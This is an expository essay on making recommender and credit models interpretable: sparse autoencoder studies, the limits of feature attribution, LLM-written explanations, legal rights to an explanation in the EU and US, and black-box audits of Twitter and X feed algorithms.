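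The tests covered films (MovieLens) and music (Last.FM), with two recommenders for each. One used matrix factorisation, and the other replaced the dot product with a small neural network. For films, the embeddings had 20 dimensions and the autoencoder had 22 units. For music, the embeddings had 100 dimensions and the autoencoder had only 70 units. These very small autoencoders have little room to separate overlapping features.

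GPT-4.5 then examined the items that most strongly activated each unit and labeled the unit if it found a consistent theme. Arviv and colleagues measured purity, the share of a unit's top items that also have that label in the dataset. Some of the results follow.

| Label | Matrix factorisation, top 10 | Top 50 | Neural network, top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
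| Horror | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Science fiction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Animation | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Crime | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Action | 0.90 | 0.60 | No unit | No unit |
| 1990s action | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Country music | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Reggae | 1.00 | 0.60 | No unit | No unit |

(A few of the published figures can't be exact shares, such as 0.95 of ten artists, so it is best to treat them all as approximate.)

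The recommenders had learned only from what people watched or played, and the autoencoder had no labels, so the units for horror and comedy emerged without anyone supplying those categories. Both models also had a unit for popularity, which a researcher probing only for genres would have missed. Its top ten items were on average among the most popular 5% in the catalogue.

Other labels fit badly. The "animation" unit in the matrix factorisation model had only four animated films in its top ten. The neural model had no general action unit, but it did have one for 1990s action films. Arviv and colleagues attribute some of the low figures to incomplete metadata, for example crime films that the dataset doesn't list as crime. That is plausible, but then a person has to decide case by case whether the label or the dataset is wrong.

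Purity is also based only on the items that activate a unit most. A unit with a purity of 1.00 for comedy may still be inactive for most comedies, and items that aren't comedies may activate it moderately.

If each label stands for one unit, the published table accounts for 16 of the 22 film units in the matrix factorisation model and 15 in the neural one. For music, it accounts for only 10 and 9 of the 70 units, respectively.

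### A thousand units and a test for each label

In *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger autoencoder, RecSAE. It represents each user vector of 64 numbers using 1,024 units, with 8 active at once. They applied it to four recommenders and four datasets, covering groceries, films, music and local businesses. The labels included gluten-free baking mixes, the *Star Trek* films, K-pop and Nordic folk music.

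Wang and colleagues also tested the labels. A language model, Llama 3, wrote a label for each unit from five cases that strongly activated the unit. The model then received the label and ten new cases, five in which the unit was strongly active and five in which it was inactive, and predicted which were which. The share of correct answers was the label's confidence score.

Three experts in recommendation then rated how well the labels fitted the items, and gave an average of 3.89 out of 4. But they rated only 100 cases, and all of these came from units that had already scored above 0.8. Only 9% to 23% of the distinct labels reached 0.8, depending on the recommender and dataset, and about 14% did overall. Guessing by coin toss would get at least eight out of ten right 5.5% of the time. (For two of the four recommenders, the published counts for films and for music are exactly the same, which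 may be a copying error.)

No expert rated the remaining units, so nobody knows what they represent. Some may be noise, and others may be familiar concepts that Llama 3 described badly. Any machine-only concepts would probably be among them.

Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure on the recommenders' original 64 numbers. Between 1 and 11 of these received a label that reached 0.8, compared with 63 to 227 of the autoencoder's units. The autoencoder has 16 times as many units to label, so the shares are closer, at about 8% for the original numbers and 14% for the autoencoder. In three of the 16 combinations of recommender and dataset, the original numbers did about as well or better.

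The test is also fairly easy to pass, because the five inactive cases were random. A label such as "baby food" will usually separate a unit's top products from random groceries, even if the unit responds to something narrower, such as organic brands of baby food. A harder test would include baby food that doesn't activate the unit.

### Combined, absorbed and nested features

An autoencoder can also divide up a model's features in misleading ways. In the example with cooking, trains and chess, suppose the autoencoder has room for a fourth unit, but the sparsity rule allows only one unit to be active per video. A unit pointing to (0.5, 0.87) would exactly reproduce videos with both cooking and trains. The recommender stores cooking and trains as two separate features, but the autoencoder would represent them as one, which researchers call feature composition.

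Absorption is more awkward for an auditor. Suppose a fashion recommender represents women's clothing as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for dresses, so a women's coat is at (1, 0) and a dress at (1, 1). If the autoencoder has one unit for each direction, a dress activates both, and the activations add up to 2. If the second unit points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can represent a dress alone with an activation of 1.41. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training tends to keep the women's clothing unit inactive for dresses. An auditor who used that unit to measure how much women's clothing people see would miss every dress. (Arviv and colleagues use "absorption" for a different fault, a unit that mixes unrelated concepts.)

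One remedy is to nest several autoencoders inside each other like Russian dolls, which is why researchers call the result a Matryoshka autoencoder:

L = Σ_m α_m ‖x − x̂^(m)‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Here x̂^(m) is the reconstruction from the first m units only, α_m sets the weight of each reconstruction, and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the activations. If the first group contains the women's clothing unit but not the dress unit, it still has to reconstruct dresses. Activating the women's clothing unit for a dress reduces the squared error from 2 to 1, which favors keeping the general unit active for specific items.

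In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) tried this on Amazon's fashion catalogue. They trained a matrix factorisation model with 20 dimensions, then a nested autoencoder with 50 units in steps of five. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled each unit from the names and categories of its top 25 products. The last 14 units received the most specific labels, such as types of women's clothing or footwear, while the first 22 mostly received broad labels like "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry".

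Alfasi and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy from general concepts to specific ones. That could be right, since the nested loss encourages this order. But "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry" describes almost everything in a fashion catalogue, so we would also expect that label if Claude could recognise nothing else that a unit's top products had in common. The first units have to reconstruct the embedding by themselves, so they probably represent much of what the recommender learned.

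They cite evidence that nesting greatly reduces absorption in language models. In their own comparison, the nested autoencoder preserved the recommendations slightly better than an ordinary one, but they didn't measure absorption. Arviv and colleagues found that nesting made little difference for films. For music, early units responded to broad audiences, such as listeners to mainstream metal, and later ones to styles such as Nordic melodic death metal.

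### What the labels leave out

These studies show that autoencoders can find some familiar concepts in recommenders. The studies are much weaker evidence that most of what a recommender has learned is familiar, because each step favours units that people can name.

The first is the choice of settings. Arviv and colleagues tuned their autoencoders to make each unit's top items as similar as possible, as did Alfasi and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that allowing more active units usually improved the reconstruction but produced fewer high-confidence labels, and chose eight units as a compromise. A setting that made the autoencoder more faithful to the recommender would often have made it look less interpretable.

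Alfasi and colleagues used Claude to label the units. Their instructions allowed it to answer "No clear concept" only if it could find no stable broad theme at all. If a label resembled an earlier one, Claude had to add a more specific subtype. These instructions help produce a complete and varied list of names, but they also make it hard for a unit to remain unnamed.

*SAERec* (2026) instead sorts its features before using them. It learns the features from product reviews, and a language model decides whether each one represents a "meaningful user intent". The lowest category combines features that are unrelated to recommendation, noisy or not meaningful. A machine-only concept could easily end up there, even if it predicted purchases well.

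A language model would also miss the meaning of the earlier unit for restless people on their phones around midnight. If it saw only the titles of the unit's top videos, about bread, a train and a chess game, it might label the unit "relaxing hobbies" or find no theme.

A unit can score as coherent even if people see nothing in common between its top items. Wang and colleagues, like Alfasi and colleagues, measure coherence by the similarity of those items in the recommender's own embedding space. If a feedback loop has led the recommender to place a bread video next to a train video, a unit that responds to both will count as coherent. The score shows only that the unit picks out a compact region of that space. It can also depend on how the recommender was trained, since some training penalties leave cosine similarity arbitrary.

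A unit can also have a sensible label and a low coherence score. In the fashion study, scores ranged from about 0.075 to 0.201. Unit 3 scored 0.076, one of the lowest, although Claude had labelled it as women's apparel. Alfasi and colleagues accept that the two measures capture different things.

The units don't capture all the information a recommender uses. Wang and colleagues replaced the original user vectors with ones reconstructed from the units, then measured the quality of the top ten recommendations with a standard score that gives more credit for correct items near the top. The score fell by between 0% and 24%, and on music it fell by more than a fifth for all four recommenders. They call performance "largely stable", which is fair for films but not for music. The information lost from the music vectors helped to predict what people would listen to, and better labels couldn't recover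 it because no unit represents it.

Two further checks would help separate the recommender's concepts from those the method creates. A researcher could train the autoencoder several times from different random starting points and trust only the units that recur. They could also apply the same procedure to a recommender trained on shuffled records, which would contain no real tastes to learn. If Claude still found "women's apparel" in many units, the label would reflect how common women's clothing is in the catalogue.

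### Changing a unit and watching the recommendations

The best reply to these doubts is that researchers can test a label by changing the unit's activation. If a unit stands for comedy, increasing its activation should make the model recommend more comedies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) reports that the effects of such changes consistently matched the units' labels.

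Wang and colleagues multiplied a unit's activation by 10 or by −10, fed the resulting vector back into the recommender, and counted how often the labelled concept appeared in the top ten recommendations. They give detailed figures, averaged across units, for one of their recommenders.

| Dataset | Activation × −10 | Unchanged | Activation × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 9.3% | 30.1% | 43.2% |
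| Films | 3.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% |
| Music | 11.2% | 23.3% | 32.3% |

The frequency of other labelled concepts changed by no more than half a percentage point. This is good evidence that the labels are at least partly accurate descriptions of what the units do. However, multiplying by −10 probably pushes a unit far outside its normal range, so the effect of ordinary variation may be much smaller. Wang and colleagues also looked for side effects only among labelled concepts, so their test would miss any unlabelled concept that the comedy unit also promoted.

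Arviv and colleagues edited an item instead of a user. When they increased one genre unit in Bob Dylan's vector, he rose into the top 30 recommendations for people who mainly listened to metal, pop or electronic music. The units give engineers some control, although Dylan's appearance in a metal fan's list doesn't show that the unit's label is complete.

The fashion study produced a much smaller effect. Alfasi and colleagues chose six units they associated with women's products and multiplied their activations by 1.5 or 0.5 for 50 users.

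| Activation of the six units | Women's products in the top 50 | Men's products in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | 54% | 30% |
| Unchanged | 53% | 31% |
| × 0.5 | 52% | 32% |

One percentage point of a 50-product list is half a product per person. The changes go in the expected direction, and halving the activations reduced lingerie and bras in particular. But Alfasi and colleagues didn't scale six other units for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of this small shift is specific to these six. They also trained the autoencoder on products but describe applying the change to users, which may have weakened the effect.

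The result may mean that gender has little influence on these recommendations, or that most of the information about it lies in other units or in the reconstruction error. Scaling six units once can't show whether the rest of the vector still contains the same information. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti dealt with this problem for politics by removing one direction after another until they could find no more.

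Researchers could also switch off all the units that have no convincing label at once and count how many recommendations change. This would roughly measure how much the system depends on concepts that nobody has named. They would need to run the same test on the reconstruction error. An auditor would also want separate results for different groups of users.

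## Explanations of single recommendations and decisions

Few people affected by a recommender or a credit model will ever inspect its units. At best they receive an explanation of one output, such as why a video appeared or why a lender refused them. They can judge whether the explanation sounds plausible, but they cannot check whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the output, without examining the model.

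### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose an app recommends a video of a train journey to someone just before midnight.

An attribution divides the credit for this output among the inputs. It might give 0.5 to the late hour, 0.3 to the phone and 0.2 to a travel video from last week. Two common methods are SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input as the inputs change gradually from a baseline to their real values.

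A stand-in is a simpler model that imitates the original and that people can use to explain it. The shadow model that Datta and colleagues built from film descriptions was a stand-in for a whole recommender. LIME builds a stand-in that imitates the model only around one case. It varies the input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted sum to them.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "if you had opened the app at noon, you would not have seen this video". Anyone who can run the model can check the explanation by changing the input and running the model again.

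A generated explanation is text written by a language model, such as "You enjoy slow, peaceful journeys, so this one should suit you." The language model may have received the recommender's calculations or only the video's title and the viewer's history, and the explanation could be the same in both cases.

### Two signals that matter only together

To calculate a Shapley value, we start with no signals, add them one at a time and record how much each one changes the score. We then average the change from each signal over every possible order of adding them.

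Suppose a score is 1 if the hour is late and the viewer is on a phone, and 0 otherwise. When both are true, whichever of "late" and "phone" we add first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so each contributes 0.5 on average. Quite different models can give these same values.

| Model | Neither signal | Late only | Phone only | Both | Shapley value of each signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
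| Both signals needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each signal adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either signal is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A viewer who reads "late hour 0.5, phone 0.5" can't tell which of the three models produced the recommendation. Switching from the phone to a television would reduce the score to 0 in the first model and to 0.5 in the second, and would change nothing in the third. The explanation doesn't show that the first model responds to the combination of a late hour and a phone.

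A stand-in model does slightly better. The weighted sum that best fits the first model's four scores also gives each signal a weight of 0.5, but it is wrong by 0.25 in every case, whereas a weighted sum fits the second model perfectly. The error on the first model can warn readers that the signals interact, if someone reports it along with the weights.

We could also calculate values for pairs of signals, which would reveal this conjunction. But a history of 100 videos contains 4,950 pairs, and a learned concept may depend on far more than two signals.

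### What attributions can't tell an applicant

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is much more general. Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have. The first, completeness, requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over some baseline:

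φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The second, linearity, applies when a model adds up functions that each depend on a single feature. Each feature's attribution must then be the same as if its function were the whole model.

Completeness causes a problem even in a credit model whose only input is income. Suppose an applicant who earns €3,000 a month scores 0.6, and the baseline, someone with no income, scores 0.2. Completeness requires the attribution to income to be 0.4, whether the score keeps rising above €3,000 or peaks at €2,000 and is already falling at €3,000. The applicant therefore can't learn from the attribution whether earning more would help. An attribution of zero doesn't show that income makes no difference either, because the applicant's score may equal the baseline's and still change sharply if their income changes.

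The proof extends this to models with many features. It chooses any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, then builds a model that has both by adjusting what the model does far away. This requires two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the applicant is asking about.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in the chosen way near the applicant and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

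Someone who has only the attributions then has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on these attributions can guarantee better results than that.

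The guarantee concerns the least favourable model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on the kinds of models that people actually train. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. They then checked whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the model's response to a tiny change, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

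Despite the theorem, all the usual methods work if the model is linear, and gradients show the effects of sufficiently small changes. Otherwise, an investigator can run the model many times with different inputs. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steeply the model can change, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing every combination of videos in a long history would be infeasible.

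The formal result also assumes that features vary continuously, as income does. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values, but it does not cover a history that records only whether someone watched each video. The table of three models shows that Shapley values can fail on such histories too.

### Removing items from a history

Researchers can test an explanation of a recommendation by deleting the items it cites. If an explanation cites four earlier films as the reason for recommending *The Lion King*, removing those films from the user's history should make *The Lion King* fall in the ranking. In *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025), Barkan, Schein and colleagues ran this test on three types of recommender. Their method, SPINRec, starts with the histories of several other users, gradually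 changes each one into the user's own history, and measures how each item affects the score along the way.

The table gives the share of recommendations that stayed in the top five after the researchers removed the four items that each method ranked as most important. A lower share is better.

| Data and recommender | SPINRec | Most similar items | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, matrix factorisation | 91.1% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
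| Films, variational autoencoder | 68.7% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
| Films, neural collaborative filtering | 63.7% | 76.2% | 93.0% |
| Music, matrix factorisation | 45.8% | 58.6% | 75.4% |
| Music, variational autoencoder | 49.8% | 67.1% | 80.4% |
| Music, neural collaborative filtering | 45.5% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Citing the most similar items in the history beat SHAP every time. However, this version of SHAP first sorts the items into ten clusters, which probably loses a lot of detail. A faster version called DeepSHAP came much closer to SPINRec. SPINRec also has an advantage because it produces several explanations and keeps the one that scores best on a fidelity measure.

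Even so, deleting SPINRec's four films left 91% of the matrix factorisation model's film recommendations in the top five. SPINRec may have picked the wrong films, or a recommendation may depend on small contributions from dozens of films. In that case, no list of four can account for it, and an app with room for one sentence can't explain it faithfully by listing films.

### When the cause has no name

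Deletion tests check whether items in a history caused a recommendation, but the cause may be a pattern that no single item contains. Suppose the earlier unit for restless people on their phones around midnight combines 200 weighted signals instead of three, and its activation leads the app to recommend the train video.

The app could accurately report that "unit 212 was at 0.9", but this would mean as little to the viewer as the neuron's 13,483 meant to Lucie, the mortgage applicant in Cappelen and Dever's example. If the cause is a latent factor, rotating the model's latent space would change the number without changing the recommendation.

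The app could instead say "because you watched *Kneading bread*". The viewer did finish that video on another restless night. But the video is only correlated with the state that activates the unit, and removing it from the history might not change the recommendation. The viewer would probably still prefer this explanation because it mentions something they remember.

An attribution to the 200 signals would avoid this mistake, but if they all mattered equally, a list of the top four would cover only 2% of the total. A counterfactual such as "You would not have seen this at noon" is more promising because it can be true and clear without naming the concept. But with 200 signals, many small changes could each change the result, and the viewer would not learn from any of them what the signals have in common.

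### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent reason for a recommendation from almost any input. In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) gave a language model unusually good input for this task. Their recommender was a constrained matrix factorisation that describes each user as a mixture of five user types, with weights that add up to 1. Each type has a predicted rating for every film. If someone is 70% one type and 30% another, and the predicted ratings of those types for a film are 5 and 3 stars, the person's predicted rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4 stars.

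This arithmetic is easy to follow, but the types had no names. A language model wrote descriptions of them, such as "The Dark Explorer", who likes *Joker* and *Pulp Fiction*, and "The Thought Provoker", who likes *Parasite* and *Fight Club*. It was instructed to make the descriptions distinctive, so the labels may make the types seem more different than they are.

Students and staff at a Belgian university each rated ten films, and 326 of them later judged three recommendations each. One group saw no explanations. The other groups read short texts that the language model wrote based on the user types, on films the person had liked, or on both. According to Manderlier and colleagues, only the texts based on user types are faithful to the model.

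People nevertheless rated the texts based on their history as more transparent, agreeing more that these texts helped them understand why they got the recommendation (p = 0.037) and how the system works (p = 0.044), although the differences were small or negligible. The combined texts scored lowest on satisfaction. Explanations did not significantly change how much people liked the recommended films.

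These results show that readers' ratings of transparency are a poor guide to whether the text came from the model's calculations, but they don't quite show that people prefer unfaithful explanations to faithful ones. For the texts based on user types, the language model was instructed to spark curiosity and not to mention the types' weights. It wrote, for example, that *Iron Man* "combines high-octane action with thoughtful storytelling", which reveals little about the model's reasoning. Several readers complained that such texts could apply to any film or any user. The history texts weren't entirely unfaithful, because a person's ratings determine their mixture of types, but the language model chose films that made a good comparison without checking which ratings had influenced the prediction.

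Readers are also poor at noticing errors. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 18 kinds of explanation for film recommendations. Some prompts included the path the recommender had followed, for example from *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, through the drama category to *Dark Water*. Others included nothing about the user or the recommender, so the explanations could only be guesses. Neither the 216 people nor the 14 language models that evaluated the explanations reliably detected content that wasn't factual. Companies therefore can't use a panel of people or language models as a substitute for checking explanations against the recommender.

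Checking an explanation's facts isn't enough either. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) describes explanations that mention real features of an item but contradict the user's preferences, such as praising a film's violence to someone who avoids it. In *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, Son and Bolton (2025) propose scoring explanations on both accuracy about the item and fit with the user's tastes. They call the first "fidelity", which elsewhere usually means faithfulness to the model. An explanation could score perfectly on both and still have nothing to do with why the system recommended the item.

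Part of the problem is that researchers have trained these systems by treating users' reviews as explanations of the model's recommendations. *FIRE* (2025) criticises this practice because a review describes someone's experience of a product, not why a system recommended it. One system it examined gave "this is a great movie" as its explanation. *FIRE* requires explanations to be based on the recommender's actual decision logic.

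Explanations can affect behaviour whether or not they are faithful. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) reports an experiment with 759 people, who were more likely to say they would watch a film when the explanation was tailored to their context than when it was generic. A provider can therefore make explanations look acceptable without making them more faithful.

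### The right to an explanation in the EU

European law requires an explanation to be more than plausible. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was contrary to the facts.

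An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

The CJEU ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse it from providing the explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides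 how much the person may see.

This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making the final decision.

An explanation would therefore fail the European test if no applicant could understand it, or if it gave a reason the system never used. But the CJEU said that a court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company may be able to comply with this kind of counterfactual explanation, without naming any learned concept.

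### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, said that this requirement also applies to "black box" models (RegReport, *Bureau clarifies that complex algorithms in credit models still subject to ECOA*, 2022). According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, lenders still had to disclose specific and accurate reasons even if they and the developers did not fully understand why such a model produced a given output.

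In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) warned that some of the data in these models may not intuitively relate to whether someone will repay a loan. The regulator provides sample forms with a checklist of common reasons for refusing a loan, but it says lenders must not rely on the checklist if its reasons don't accurately and specifically explain the refusal (CFPB, 2024).

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Steptoe reports that the CFPB also withdrew a statement on immigration status and credit in January 2026. Another firm, Cooley, notes that the CFPB now issues guidance "only where necessary", and that this latest withdrawal made no substantive change to the Act or to Regulation B, which implements it. Withdrawing a circular doesn't repeal the law it interprets, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons,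 but they no longer have the regulator's official view of what that means for an opaque model.

It is less clear whether a true but incomprehensible reason would satisfy US law. "Unit 212 was at 0.9" is accurate and, in a narrow sense, specific, but it would be odd to call it a reason for refusing a loan. A lender would more likely cite some of the unit's inputs, such as the hours at which the applicant shops. If those were the main inputs, citing them might well meet a requirement that reasons be specific and accurate, even if the applicant understood each one but not why they matter together.

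Explanations based on inputs are useful to someone who wants a different result, but much less useful to someone who wants to dispute the decision. The CJEU treats helping people exercise their right to contest an automated decision as the main purpose of the explanation. Suppose a lender truthfully tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with another €200 a month. She knows what to change, but she can't tell whether the model's other signals together penalise people from her neighbourhood. To find out, someone would have to compare the results of many applicants.

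## Testing from outside, and the groups an auditor cannot name

Someone with the results of 20,000 loan applications could test whether a lender's model penalises a neighbourhood. If the lender refuses 30% of applicants from that neighbourhood and 15% of applicants elsewhere with similar incomes and debts, the people it refused there have good grounds for a complaint, whatever the model computes internally.

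In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. The main argument for this approach is that an auditor can count harmful outcomes without understanding the learned concept behind them. A refused loan, a month of dieting videos or the wrong drug does the same harm whether or not that concept has a name. Clinical trials can likewise show that a drug works before anyone knows how. Counting outputs also avoids some problems with interpreting a model's internal numbers. For example, rotating the latent factors changes those numbers but none of the recommendations.

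Reading a recommender's code can't replace testing it from outside. X has published its recommendation code, but outsiders can't verify it without the learned weights and production data, as Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. The patterns auditors look for also tend to emerge from what a system optimises, so they may not appear in any line of code.

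### Test accounts, donated data and experiments

Auditors can create test accounts, also called sock puppets, and record what the platform shows them, as Kaplan and colleagues did with their cooking account on TikTok. The auditor controls everything a test account does, so if two sets of accounts differ in only one respect and their feeds consistently diverge, that difference is the likely cause. However, a scripted account may behave so unlike a person that auditors can learn little from its feed about what real users see.

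*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports a common criticism of automated audits. Feeds reflect what the algorithm has learned about users' preferences, so an auditor who doesn't control for behaviour can't say that the algorithm amplifies anything. If a 55-year-old sees angrier posts than a 25-year-old, the platform may be responding to their ages or to what each of them clicks on. Morosini and colleagues define the part that is due to age alone as

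Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here E means the average, Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, s₁ and s₀ are two profiles that differ only in age, and π is a fixed way of behaving. The study used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to operate the accounts so that π would stay fixed. Each account had a written persona with a political outlook and a background. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some showed the platform a different age, name or location.

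Donated data capture the behaviour and histories of real people, who either install a browser extension that copies their feed or ask the platform for their own records. But volunteers may not be typical users, and their data don't show what they would have seen under a different system.

A randomised experiment assigns each person a version of the feed at random. With enough people, the groups will be alike in almost every other way, so a clear difference afterwards must come from the feed. This is the best way to find out whether a feed changes what people think or do. It usually requires either the platform's cooperation or a setting that users can change.

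### Who gets more reach

Twitter ran one of the largest such experiments itself. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a feed that simply showed the newest tweets first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of users who had the personalised feed. They measured the amplification of a set of tweets T as

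amplification(T) = (share of personalised group who saw T ÷ share of control group who saw T) − 1

If 10% of the control group and 15% of the personalised group saw at least one tweet from a party, that party's amplification was 50%.

The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant, the ranking amplified the main party of the right significantly more than the main party of the left. Amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals in Canada, and 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour in the UK. Far-left and far-right parties generally received less amplification than moderate ones.

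When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians instead of parties, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each. In the chronological feed, every politician reaches a different 100 people, so each party reaches 200. In an equally large group with the personalised feed, every politician reaches 200 people, so each politician's amplification is 100%. The first party's politicians both reach the same 200 people, so the party's amplification is 0%. The second party's politicians reach different people, so the party reaches 400 and its amplification is 100%. Whether the algorithm favours the second party therefore depends on whether the auditor measures amplification by party or by politician.

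The choice of labels also affected the results. Huszár and colleagues studied how Twitter's ranking amplified links to American news articles, applying two organisations' ratings of political bias to the same ranking. With the AllSides ratings, partisan sources on both sides received more amplification than centrist ones, and the right received slightly more than the left. With the Ad Fontes Media ratings, the partisan left stood out for its low amplification, at 10.5%.

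The control group was also partly exposed to personalisation, since its members saw tweets that people with personalised feeds had shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the measured differences too small.

### Whether people want what they get

Platforms often treat engagement as a sign that people want to see something. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this assumption on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users who donated data through a browser extension (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

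The table gives the average difference between the two sets, in standard deviations of the chronological set. A positive number means Twitter's ranking scored higher.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
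| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. This suggests that what people engage with can differ from what they would choose on reflection.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each user said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want is therefore not a neutral standard for an audit either. This feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, so a platform with millions to choose from might do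 better.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, but a later study supports the main finding. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 X users with their answers to a survey on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to enter the personalised feed than posts that matched them (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

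### Whether the feed changes minds

In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a personalised feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could therefore run a randomised experiment without the company's help, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid American users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the personalised one.

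The table compares people who had to switch feeds with those who stayed on their original one. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switched to personalised | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
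| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. Switching to the personalised feed shifted an index of all the questions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views. Neither switch affected people's party allegiance or how warmly they felt towards each party.

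Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The personalised feed led some users to follow conservative activists, and these users kept following them after leaving the feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to personalisation contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Another possible reason is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from those who kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics made little difference, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality.

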